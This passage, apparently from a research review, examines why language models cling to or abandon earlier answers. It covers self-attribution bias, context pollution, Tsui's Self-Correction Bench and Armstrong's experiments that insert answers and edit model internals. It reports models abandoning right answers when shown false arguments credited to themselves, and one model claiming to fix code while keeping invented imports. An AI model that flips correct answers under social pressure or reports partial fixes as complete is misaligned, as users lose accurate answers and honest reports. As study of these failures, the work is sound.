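Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, did a similar test with factual multiple-choice questions. They had each model write an argument for a wrong option. In a new session, they asked the model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument. In one condition, they added a note saying that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session when asked the same question.

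The note made all seven models more likely to abandon their right answers, by 7.1 points on average. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 7.0 for GPT-5.1, but less than one point for Gemma-4-26B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's rate could not rise much, since it already abandoned 97.3 per cent of its right answers without the note.

The note crediting a false argument to the model made that argument more persuasive, even against the answer the model had just given in the same conversation. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared this with an argument that had no stated source, but not with one credited to another model. Some of the increase may therefore come from naming any source at all. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, attributing wrong advice to a professor or a session organiser instead of another participant raised a model's error rate by more than 10 points.

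### Preferring its own writing

Other studies test whether models rate their own text more highly than text from other sources. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) review several of these in *Self-Attribution Bias*, and credit Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) with showing that GPT-4 can recognise its own text and that this ability is linked to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler cause: models give higher scores to text they find more predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it almost by definition. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that the preference extends to text from related models.

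A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so the preference may be harmless. According to Khullar and colleagues, W.-L. Chen and others (2025) checked this on questions with verifiable answers and found that the preference was most problematic when models were wrong.

*AI–AI bias* reports that models favour text written by language models over text written by people, which is a broader preference than one for their own work. This preference is hard to measure because models tend to pick whichever text they see first. GPT-4 picked the first about 73 per cent of the time when comparing descriptions of films, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders.

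If predictability is the cause, a model could favour its earlier answer without recognising it as its own. It would favour the answer because the wording is the kind it tends to produce, and it would favour the same wording equally in someone else's message. This preference depends on who actually generated the text, whereas Wang and Koch changed only who was said to have written it.

Other studies look at how models judge choices they have already made. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models on memory and evaluation tasks adapted from research on people, and found that models may judge options in ways that support their initial choices. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate an action as more correct or less risky when its place in the conversation marks it as their own, but that telling them outright that they had produced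 it made little difference.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the experiments on wording, in which the word "your" alone could change a model's answer. The tasks were different, though. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge an action, while Wang and Koch asked them to take a position on a dilemma.

### The objection that no motive is needed

The main objection to this explanation is that a language model continues text, so an earlier answer would influence later ones whoever wrote it. Armstrong's experiment supports this view, since inserting a single Yes or No shifted the models' answers to a different question. Most of that shift came from a change along one direction in each model's internal values.

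*Position Matters More Than Channel* tested the objection directly, using Qwen3.5-27B and 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The model first answered each question and gave its reasoning. It then received a message in which another participant recommended a wrong option, sometimes with a false argument.

With nothing before the message, the model gave up 27.6 per cent of its right answers when the participant only named an option, and 40.2 per cent when there was an argument. In two other conditions, the model also saw its original reasoning and answer, either as its own previous turn or in the user's message, as another participant's solution. This is how much each version reduced the effect of the wrong advice, in percentage points:

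| Advice | Reasoning shown as the model's own | Same reasoning credited to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong option | 22.3 | 22.2 |
| Adds a false argument | 16.3 | 15.8 |

The protection was almost the same under either name, so most of it did not depend on the text appearing to be the model's own. The reasoning also protected errors. When the model's first answer was wrong and a participant named the right option, the model corrected its answer 80.2 per cent of the time with nothing before the message, but 23.3 per cent of the time when it could see its own earlier reasoning.

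The result is for one model, and the data are compatible with an ownership effect of up to about five points. Qwen also wrote the reasoning credited to another participant, so the experiment cannot detect a preference based on familiar wording.

This seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues, who found that the bias disappeared when they credited the answer to another model. One possible reason is that Gemma saw only a bare answer, so the source was the main clue to how far to trust it. A worked solution contains an argument that the model can follow whoever wrote it. The Qwen experiment could have tested this because it included bare answers under both names, but about a fifth of the outputs in the condition with another participant's answer reached the length limit. The remaining results do not even show whether that answer made the model more or less vulnerable.

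The simplest form of the objection cannot explain every result. If only the content of the earlier text influenced the model, it would not have mattered whether Gemma's answer came from itself or another model, whether GPT-4o's supposed position was described as "your" answer, or whether a note credited an argument to the model. Tsui's comparison of the same error in the user's message and in the model's own turn is similarly hard to explain by content alone.

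A broader version of the objection can account for these results, because the label saying who gave an answer is also text. A model may have learned that its own earlier answers are more reliable than a stranger's, or that a speaker's later statements usually agree with their earlier ones. Either would make attribution matter as information about the answer, without any motive to defend it.

A more distinctive prediction of dissonance theory is that people change their attitudes more when they believe they acted freely. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's attitudes shifted after it wrote an essay, and that the shift depended on free choice, as it does in people. An essay that is still in the context could pull later answers towards it, but that alone would not explain why free choice matters. However, offering a choice changes the prompt, and GPT-4o learned from human writing,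 in which people who choose to argue for a view usually hold it. If the model learned this pattern, it could reproduce it without feeling any discomfort.

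## Second explanation: the model treats earlier text as evidence

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict how texts continue, and the start of a text gives many clues about the rest. A forum post with three spelling mistakes in its first line will probably contain more. An essay that calls Sydney the capital of Australia in its first paragraph will probably do so again at the end. To predict such texts well, a model has to infer from the words so far who is writing, why, and what they believe.

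The second explanation is that a chat model treats its own replies, like other earlier text, as evidence about the speaker and the task. A wrong answer is part of the text the model must continue, so it makes further wrong answers more likely, even if the model has no attachment to it. For example, a text that opens by saying there is a route from one city to another usually goes on to describe the route. GPT-4 would therefore list flights after wrongly answering "Yes", even if it could recognise one of them as invented.

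Earlier text can serve as evidence in two ways, which predict different errors. If the model takes a wrong answer as evidence that the speaker is unreliable, it should make more mistakes of all kinds, even on unrelated questions. If it instead treats the wrong answer as an established fact, it should repeat that particular mistake and draw conclusions from it.

### A toy example with two speakers

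The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has learned that 90 per cent of speakers in a certain kind of conversation are careful and get 5 per cent of their answers wrong, while the other 10 per cent are careless and get 60 per cent wrong. The model doesn't know which speaker it is continuing. Before any answer, the predicted error rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105, or 10.5 per cent.

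Now the first answer turns out to be wrong. Careless speakers account for 0.06 of that 0.105, so the probability that this speaker is careless rises from 10 per cent to 0.06 ÷ 0.105, or 57 per cent. The predicted error rate for the next answer is

0.43 × 0.05 + 0.57 × 0.60 ≈ 0.36, or about 36 per cent.

The same calculation for other conversations gives:

| Conversation so far | Probability that the speaker is careless | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
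|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | 10% | 10.5% |
| One right | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| One wrong | 57% | 36% |
| Two wrong | 94% | 57% |
| One wrong, then one right | 36% | 25% |
| One wrong, then five right | 1.7% | 6.0% |

In this explanation, errors make further errors more likely even though no speaker is defending the earlier ones. The effect depends heavily on how sure the model was at first that the speaker was careful. If 99.9 per cent of speakers were careful, one error would raise the predicted error rate only from 5.1 to 5.7 per cent. Developers train a chat model to continue every conversation as a competent assistant, so one might expect it to start out nearly certain that the speaker is careful.

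Chakrabarti's finding that unsupported claims tend to follow one another resembles the pattern in the table but is much weaker. A simpler explanation is that a model that knows little about an obscure subject will often get two claims in a row wrong, even if the first doesn't influence the second. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to insert the first answer.

### One inserted word and the next question

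Armstrong did this with opinions, in the experiment with inserted Yes and No answers. It used six questions about each of 120 subjects from four areas (activities, foods, animals and social groups). Pairing every question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, gave 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all. In the main version, the system message told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey.

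Armstrong measured the answer to the second question as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

ℓ = ln(P(Yes) ÷ P(No)).

The coupling between two questions is the difference that the first answer makes to this figure:

κ = ℓ after an inserted Yes − ℓ after an inserted No.

Suppose a model says Yes to "Is chess physically demanding?" with probability 0.3 if it earlier said that chess is a sport, and 0.2 if it earlier said that it isn't. The log-odds are −0.85 and −1.39, and the coupling is the difference between them, 0.54. A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the model more likely to give the same answer to the second question, and a negative coupling means that it makes the model less likely to.

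Changing the inserted word shifted the probability of a Yes to the next question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. Armstrong describes the earlier answer as acting as evidence in the context, and takes the idea from Bigelow and others (2026), who treat a language model as holding beliefs about hidden concepts and updating them as it processes examples.

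### Removing one direction

Armstrong then looked for the place where the network keeps track of the earlier answer. A model's internal state at each token is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a direction is a fixed combination of them. The search had three steps:

1. **Record the difference.** For each question, Armstrong recorded the internal state at the inserted answer, once for Yes and once for No, and subtracted one from the other.
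2. **Average it.** Averaging these differences over many questions gave one shared direction, *g*, for each layer of a model.
3. **Remove it.** In conversations about other subjects, Armstrong edited the internal state *h* at every token, across a range of layers. The edit replaced the amount of *g* in the state with *m*, the average amount in ordinary text, and left the rest of the state alone: *h* becomes *h* − ((*h* · *g*) − *m*)*g*.

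The edit left at most 17 per cent of the coupling in any model, however confident the model had been in its second answer. When Armstrong made the same edit along a random direction in the 19 post-trained models, 75 to 106 per cent of the coupling remained.

A Yes about chess and a Yes about tomatoes therefore change the model's internal state in much the same direction, and that shared direction accounts for nearly all their influence on the next answer. A direction shared by answers about chess, tomatoes and politicians can encode little more than the fact that the last answer was Yes, which is far simpler than a representation of who is speaking and what they believe.

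Removing the direction *g* also changed some models' answers when the context contained no earlier answer. This happened even with a gentler version of the edit, which left the first token of the conversation alone and did little damage to general ability. After this edit, Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer as the unedited model to only 60 per cent of single questions, Qwen3-4B to 66 per cent and Qwen2.5-0.5B to 78 per cent. In these models, at least, *g* carries part of a general leaning towards Yes or No, so removing it affects more than the influence of past answers.

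### Answers that push the other way

If a model uses its earlier answer as a premise, answering Yes to one question should usually make it more likely to answer Yes to related ones. This held in the three base models, where the coupling was positive for 63, 74 and 93 per cent of pairs. In 15 of the 19 post-trained models, however, the coupling was positive for fewer than half of the pairs, so the first answer usually pushed the second in the opposite direction.

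Some negative couplings are sensible inferences. A person who calls a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable. But the questions' meaning cannot account for all of them. Armstrong's questions about social groups include whether most members are honest, trustworthy, competent and respected, and whether they care about the public good. Someone who answers one of these favourably will usually answer the others favourably too. Pairs drawn from these five questions make up about 17 per cent of the whole set, but one release of Qwen3-4B had a positive coupling for only 12 per cent of all pairs. Even if all of those were in this group, roughly three in ten of the group's pairs would have gone the wrong way, with one favourable answer about lawyers, for example, making the next less likely.

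Whether the effect was positive or negative depended mainly on how the second question responded to *g*, and much less on how strongly the first answer had been recorded. Armstrong tested this by adding a fixed amount of *g* to the internal state and checking which way the answer moved. In the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, the answer didn't move the opposite way on any question. It did on 49 per cent of questions in post-trained Mistral-7B, 14 per cent in post-trained Qwen3-4B, and 96 per cent in the later Qwen3-4B release. There are only three comparisons between base and post-trained models, but post-training increased the share in all of them.

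Changing the system message could also reverse the sign. Armstrong reran six models with a message that described the model as a helpful assistant, and with the survey questions reworded as statements to mark True or False. The table shows the percentage of pairs with a positive coupling.

| Model | Survey respondent | Helpful assistant | True/False survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (later release) | 12 | 81 | 18 |
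| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 33 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47 | 49 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 46 | 33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 59 | 35 |

The jump from 12 to 81 per cent came from one sentence about who was answering. This fits the idea that a model uses every clue to the speaker's identity, but it does not explain why a randomly selected adult would keep reversing their answers. Perhaps short questionnaires tend to mix Yes and No answers, so the model expects a change after each Yes. But if the inference account can be made to explain both persistence and reversal, finding either one is not evidence for it.

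Negative couplings are just as hard to reconcile with the first explanation, because a model that favoured its own answers would be unlikely to keep contradicting them. Armstrong did not test that explanation directly, since every inserted answer was in the model's own turn, not the user's. Many of the questions also have no right answer, so the experiment does not show that one factual mistake leads to another.

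### Errors carried through real conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, use "context pollution" to mean errors, assumptions or style that pass from a model's earlier replies into later ones. (A different Huang led the 2023 study of self-correction.) They took 150 conversations from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations, and had GPT-5.2 reply to the users' messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged, for each new reply, whether an earlier one had harmed it.

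The judge found pollution in 104 of 729 turns (14.3 per cent) and in 59 of the 150 conversations. In the most common type, with 39 turns, the model kept following the story or task of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. Another 30 turns reused faulty or outdated code, and 27 repeated a false fact. Six involved reasoning habits and one a misapplied formula, which leaves one turn unassigned.

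The clearest cases involve code. A user asked for a plot made with UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and GPT-5.2 wrote a function with a setting suited to UMAP. When the user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", GPT-5.2 rewrote the function for that method but kept the old setting, which TSNE could not use. When the researchers hid the earlier replies, the model wrote working code.

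In one maths problem, Qwen3-4B used its own invention as a premise. It had to work out what John would earn by selling planks from an 80-foot tree. Told only the height, it assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. At each later turn it built on the previous figure, going from 35.4 cubic feet of usable wood to 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and finally $97.80. The right answer is $96. The error came from the first volume, which should have been 43.6 cubic feet and which Qwen never recalculated. The assumed width should not have affected the answer, because it cancels out when one volume is divided by another.

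That error was the model's own. This is less certain for the 104 polluted turns, because the researchers' main experiments used the replies in the original logs as the conversation history, and GPT-4 models wrote those replies. Some of the errors that GPT-5.2 carried over may therefore have been another model's, placed under GPT-5.2's own header, in which case they would count as inserted answers.

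### What the filler test can show

Long conversations may degrade a model's replies regardless of what the conversations contain. To test this, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged turns in the three most common categories and replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, using Wikipedia passages, or random Python code where the original problem had been code. They left the user's messages unchanged and had GPT-5.2 reply again. The same judge found pollution in none of the 96 turns. The researchers concluded that pollution comes mainly from the content of earlier replies, and less from the length of the conversation.

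One weakness is that they chose these turns because the judge had flagged them, and they do not report rerunning them with the original history. GPT-5.2's wording varies from run to run, and the judge's confidence in its original verdicts was only moderate, averaging between 0.74 and 0.77, so some flags would have disappeared even with the original history. But chance alone cannot explain why they all did. Even if the judge had flagged turns at random at its overall rate of 14.3 per cent, a second run would have produced about 14 flags among 96 turns, and the probability of getting none would be less than one in a million.

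The judge's criterion is a more serious weakness. The researchers asked it whether a reply had suffered from the content of earlier replies, for instance by repeating an error or reusing incorrect code. A random Wikipedia passage contains no wrong import line and no false claim about the novel under discussion, so GPT-5.2 had almost nothing to carry over. If the model had made the original mistake again on its own, the judge would have had no reason to call it pollution. The fall from 96 to zero was therefore almost guaranteed, and it does not show how many of the new replies were right.

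It also doesn't settle whether length matters. A model that lost track of the user's instructions in a long conversation would give worse replies, but the judge counted those only if they followed an earlier reply. A stronger test would keep every earlier reply and correct only the errors, holding length, subject and style constant, and then check whether the later reply was correct. The same study does compare the quality of replies when the model sees shortened histories, without relying on the pollution judge.

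The filler test is relevant to the idea of the unreliable speaker. GPT-5.2's context showed an assistant that had answered every message with irrelevant text. In the toy example, such a record would make more nonsense very likely. But GPT-5.2 evidently didn't continue in the same way, since the judge flagged nothing. In one reply it apologised for its earlier messages, calling them "unrelated garbage text". Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model regards text in the assistant's turns as its own and may give it special weight. The apology also shows that a model can disown such text when the fault is obvious enough.

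### An early guess as a bet on a typical user

The inference account can also explain premature commitment. In a sharded conversation, the model has to guess what the user wants before the user has finished. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that guessing early is a reasonable strategy. (This is not the Liu team that tested neutral review prompts.) Training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones, so a model fills the gaps with what a typical user would mean and offers a provisional answer.

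They split the problem into working out the user's intent and carrying out the task:

P(reply | conversation) = the sum, over all possible intents, of P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation).

The first factor in each term is the model's ability to do a clearly specified task, and the second is its guess about which task the user has in mind. On this view, models lose points in sharded conversations mainly because they guess the wrong task, while their ability stays the same.

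In Jay's snowball problem, suppose that four in five users who give the rate and the target without mentioning melting have no further conditions to add. An answer of 3 hours is then right four times in five, and a model that always waited for more information would be unhelpful to most users. This explains why the model guesses 3 hours, but not why it keeps that answer after learning that the snowballs melt, which rules out the simple reading.

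Liu and colleagues fill this gap by suggesting a second misreading, in which models often take a user's next fragment as confirming what they have assumed when the user means it as a correction. This is plausible for the test they studied, because Laban and Hayashi's simulated user never objected to a wrong answer, while a real person often would. A model that has learned to treat a lack of objection as agreement would misread this simulated user, even though it would be right about many real people.

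They also argue, less convincingly, that no increase in model size can close the gap, because a user's messages leave out information and a model cannot recover what is not in the conversation. This holds halfway through the conversation, but by the last turn the simulated user has revealed every piece, and models' performance dropped little when they received the same pieces in one message. Missing information is therefore not the cause of whatever goes wrong by the end.

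### Rewriting the request

To test their account, Liu and colleagues put a second model, which they call a mediator, between the user and the assistant. It works as follows:

1. Another model compares conversations that failed with the single complete request that succeeded on the same task, and writes down general rules for interpreting users. The researchers used five examples per task and left them out of the later test.
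2. The mediator receives these rules and the conversation so far, and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice.
3. The assistant answers the rewritten request and sees nothing else.

They tested this on four of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, with the pieces in a logical order. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Model | Complete request | Sharded conversation | Sharded, with mediator |
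|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's score on complete requests as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.05.)

The mediator recovered about 60 per cent of the loss for each model. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a summary of the conversation, which gave 54.7, and with a memory system that stored facts about the user, which gave 56.5. Both were barely above the 53.6 of the ordinary sharded conversation. The researchers conclude that the model had the facts it needed but failed to infer how the user wanted them applied.

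The result also has a simpler reading. The assistant saw only the rewritten request, so the rewriting removed its own earlier replies as well as the ambiguity. Under one of the rules printed in the paper, the mediator collects only details given by the user and ignores the assistant's responses. A model that was persisting with its earlier answer, for any reason, would improve once that answer was removed. Separating the two readings would require showing the assistant the clarified request with its old replies still in the conversation.

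There is also little sign that the task required much interpretation. The mediator restored models to 80–86 per cent of their scores on complete requests. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, listing the pieces in one message did better, though with different models. The rules came from the simulated user's behaviour, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users in current tests behave much alike. It is unclear how well such rules would work for people who do object, change their minds or thank the model for a correct answer.

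### What the inference account leaves unexplained

This account explains why a model can assert something that it would call false in a new conversation. Predicting what a speaker will say next is a different task from judging whether a claim is true. The account also fits the finding that Qwen's earlier reasoning protected its answers almost as well when the researchers credited that reasoning to someone else. Even choice-supportive bias could be an inference, if the model treats a visible answer as evidence that there were good reasons for it.

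This explanation succeeds partly because it is flexible. An objection from the user is evidence too, so the explanation can account for a model changing its answer after "Are you sure?" as easily as for a model keeping it. It can't predict which will happen without a measure of how much weight the model gives to each piece of text.

The idea of an unreliable speaker, from the toy example, also lacks direct support. One could test it by inserting a plainly wrong answer to a history question, asking about something unrelated such as arithmetic, and comparing the error rate with the rate after a correct answer. Armstrong's pairs always concerned the same subject, and most of the pollution that Huang and colleagues recorded involved specific content, such as a particular setting, an invented fact or an old task. Models may well treat earlier replies as premises without inferring anything about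 the speaker's competence.

Treating text as a premise still doesn't explain why a model keeps it after being told that it is wrong. In another conversation that Huang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.2 wrote code for Vico, a library for drawing charts, and imported parts of the library from locations that don't exist. The user replied that the code was wrong and gave the proper syntax. GPT-5.2 answered "You're right" and changed the function names that the user had corrected, but it kept the invented locations. A reader who had just learned that the function names were wrong would have good reason to doubt the lines that import them.

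## Third explanation: models were rarely trained to retract

The third explanation concerns what a model has learned to write next, whereas the first two concern how it treats a mistake already in the context. A language model continues a reply the way replies usually continue in its training data, and in post-training examples the assistant hardly ever says something false and then takes it back. On this view, a chat model often has the information to correct its mistake, and would correct the same mistake in someone else's message, but has had little training in doing so in its own.

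Tsui makes the fullest case for this explanation and traces the missing habit of retracting to two sources. People who write example replies or choose between replies strongly favour polished text without errors. Much of the remaining training data comes from other models, which learned from human examples and preferences, so their text has the same gap.

If this explanation is right, a small amount of training on corrections should make a model correct itself more often, even if that training teaches it no new facts about the questions.

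### The same error under two headers

Self-Correction Bench, which Tsui published in 2025 and revised in 2026, puts the same error either at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message. It has three sets of questions:

- 286 very simple ones, such as adding 1 to a number, naming the letter after A or choosing the larger of two numbers, each with a wrong answer.
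- 1,313 school maths problems. GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into a correct solution, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the faulty reasoning to check that it led to a wrong answer.
- 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had really made.

Tsui ran 14 open-weight chat models at a temperature of zero and counted how often each one reached the right final answer despite the error. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies, and on a sample of 238 its grades matched those of both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 95.0 per cent of cases.

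The self-correction blind spot is the gap between the two conditions, expressed as a proportion:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for instance, reached the right answer to 0.906 of the simple questions when the error was the user's and 0.462 when it was in its own turn. Since 0.462 ÷ 0.906 is 0.51, its blind spot is 0.49, so it failed on about half of what it could otherwise correct. (This model learned from a reasoning model's output and is not one of the 14.)

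Because the blind spot is a proportion, it can be large even when the difference in correction rates is small. On the harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1 per cent of the errors in the user's message and 2.0 per cent of those in its own turn, a difference of 16 points that gives a blind spot of 0.89. In the first example, the blind spot was only 0.49, but the difference was 44 points.

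The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across the 14 models and three sets. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers, including those from a further test in which Tsui added one word after the error in the model's turn.

| Where the error was | Simple questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
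| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Model's turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the simple questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected one of the 286. Raising the temperature to 0.6 made little difference to these results, and neither did letting models write four times as much on the harder maths problems.

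Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, two commercial models that accepted a prefill, had smaller but substantial blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 per cent. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7 per cent of the simple errors in a user's message but 42.7 per cent of those in its own turn. Outside maths, four of the open-weight models had an average blind spot of 62.8 per cent on the logic and object-tracking solutions that Tyen and colleagues had used.

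### What else differs between the two conditions

Moving the error from the user's message to the model's turn changes the header and also where the model starts writing. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem afresh without noticing the mistake. When the error is in the model's turn, the model is partway through a reply or at the end of one. "The answer is 3." already looks like a complete answer, so a likely next token is the one that ends the turn. In Tsui's example, the model outputs that token.

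Tsui acknowledges that this design cannot vary speaker and position separately, and therefore makes claims only about the error's role in the conversation, not about who wrote it. Position may account for much of the gap. In the experiment on wrong advice, Qwen's own reasoning protected its answer almost as well under another participant's name as under Qwen's own header.

Every question in the benchmark also comes with a wrong answer, so a model that always changed its answer would do well, particularly on the 142 simple questions that offer only two numbers to choose from. The benchmark does not show whether a model that corrects its errors would also keep its right answers, which was the main difficulty when researchers asked models to review their answers.

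### How often "Wait" appears in training data

To link the gap to training, Tsui counted seven words and phrases that often introduce a correction: "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Models used them more often when the error was the user's than when it was their own, by 179.5 per cent on the school maths problems and 73.6 per cent on the harder ones.

Tsui then counted the same words in eight published sets of post-training examples:

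| Training data | Median per example | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary sets, including OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 (reasoning traces) | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts (reasoning traces) | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 (reasoning traces) | 170 | 278 |

A reasoning trace is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. In the five ordinary sets, at least half the examples contain none of these words, and few contain more than one.

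These word counts are stronger evidence about the ordinary sets than about the reasoning traces. An example that contains none of the words probably contains no correction. But a trace with 170 of them does not contain 170 corrections, because "But" and "However" also introduce ordinary contrasts. The counts are also not adjusted for length. Half of the examples in the third set of traces, s1K-1.1, contain none of the words, even though they come from reasoning data.

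The counts only show that the gap and the lack of corrections occur together. To show that one causes the other, someone has to change the training.

### Adding 5,306 traces

Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B with two passes over 5,306 traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, none longer than 1,024 tokens. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added weights. This cut the average blind spot by 76.0 per cent. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers before and after training.

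| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 79.7 → 67.8 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 83 → 9 |
| School maths | 65.2 → 55.6 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 97 → 35 |
| Harder maths | 18.1 → 29.5 | 2.0 → 23.2 | 89 → 21 |

The model became much better at correcting errors in its own turn. On the first two sets it also became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, which makes the blind spot look smaller. If the model had still corrected 79.7 per cent of the user's simple errors, its blind spot on those errors would have been 22 per cent instead of 9.

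More than 98 per cent of the traces came from subjects other than maths, because the length limit removed most of the maths ones. The training can therefore hardly have taught the model to solve the test problems, so it probably taught a general way of continuing. This result is the strongest evidence for the third explanation, since it shows that changing the training data alone can remove most of the gap, at least in one model.

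It is less clear which feature of the traces caused the improvement. They contain corrections, but they also contain a lot of long working, and a model that has learned to keep writing after stating an answer is less likely to stop at "The answer is 3." Tsui concludes from a comparison run on the same data that the error-correcting content accounts for a large share of the improvement. However, the text that remained in that run still included working that ruled out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is much like correction.

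Reasoning models, which learn from far more of such text, had small blind spots in the same benchmark. Some had negative ones, meaning they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Llama-3.3-70B had blind spots of 46, 69 and 32 per cent on the three sets. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training that model on reasoning traces, had blind spots of 11, −3 and −5 per cent.

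The Qwen3 models complicate the explanation. Their developers trained a single network to answer both with and without long reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B corrected 89.4 per cent of the errors in its own turn with long reasoning and 4.5 per cent without it. Its training included a great many corrections, but this behaviour didn't carry over to ordinary replies. Tsui suggests that the format of the conversation determines which kind of text the model produces. The explanation therefore has to be narrower. Models may fail to retract because their training included few retractions in the kind of reply they are writing.

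### What one added word does

Tsui's simplest intervention required no training. Reasoning models often start with "Wait" when they find an error in their own turn. QwQ-32B did so in 72.5 per cent of cases on the school maths problems. Tsui therefore wrote "Wait" after the error in the turns of the 14 ordinary models and let them continue. The blind spot fell from 64.5 per cent to about 7 per cent, a relative reduction of 89.3 per cent.

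On the school maths problems, accuracy rose from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent. A model has to work out a specific number to get these right, and can't just abandon the wrong answer, so the ability to solve them was already there. In its ordinary mode, Qwen3-32B became almost as good at correcting errors in its own turn with the word (79.3 per cent) as it was with long working.

The result also fits the second explanation. "Wait" stops the model from ending its turn, but it also suggests that something is wrong. In training text, a writer who says "Wait" after a claim usually goes on to question it, so the model may simply treat the word as evidence about what comes next. "Wait" also resembles "Are you sure?", which made models drop right answers as well as wrong ones. The benchmark has no right answers in the model's turn, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model drop one.

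### Editing the speaker inside the network

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each school maths problem, Tsui recorded the state at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message, and subtracted the second state from the first. The average difference is a direction that represents the error's role in the conversation. Li and colleagues had edited similar differences to change which passages a model claimed as its own.

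While a model was processing an error in its own turn, Tsui subtracted this direction from its state at a single token and a single layer, which moved the state towards what it would be for a user's error. These are the percentages of school maths problems that each model then got right:

| Strength of the edit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 27.2 |
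| 3 | 25.8 | 31.4 |
| 5 | 31.4 | 60.8 |
| No edit, error in the user's message | 65.2 | 89.5 |

At strengths up to 3, an edit of the same size in a random direction changed little, and an edit in the opposite direction reduced corrections in Llama. The direction from school maths also helped on the harder maths problems and, for Llama, on the simple questions. At a strength of 5, however, Llama's score on the simple questions fell from 48.6 to 27.3 per cent. At that strength, Llama sometimes wrote a new assistant header before its correction, as if its earlier words were a user's message.

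At a strength of 3, the edit recovered a little over a third of the gap between the two conditions for Llama on school maths.

Tsui then tested whether "Wait" works the same way by measuring how far the word moved the internal state along this direction. It moved Llama's state as far as an edit of strength 0.09 would, and Qwen's as far as an edit of strength 0.01. These shifts are far too small to matter, so the two interventions work in nearly separate ways. Tsui suspects that "Wait" draws on an association, learned in pretraining, between such words and re-examining earlier text.

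These experiments establish that the role a model assigns to an error influences whether the model corrects it, but not that training on polished replies created the difference. A model would also represent its own text differently if it favoured its own answers or had learned to expect different things from the two speakers. The direction shows where the network stores the distinction, but the experiment with 5,306 traces is better evidence of where the habit comes from.

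### Errors the models really made

The benchmark's figures come from inserted errors, and Tsui warns that 64.5 per cent is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. The relevant test for that uses models' own errors. In it, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of their errors when these were presented as a user's.

Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the figure for maths errors in one of the two collections, but only to between 10.5 and 12.5 per cent. The same models did far better on inserted errors. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5 per cent of the mistakes GPT-4.1 had planted in school maths problems when the user presented them, but only 6.4 per cent of its own mistakes from a collection of maths solutions. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty, but it suggests that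 the lack of a habit is not the main obstacle to correcting most of a small model's own errors.

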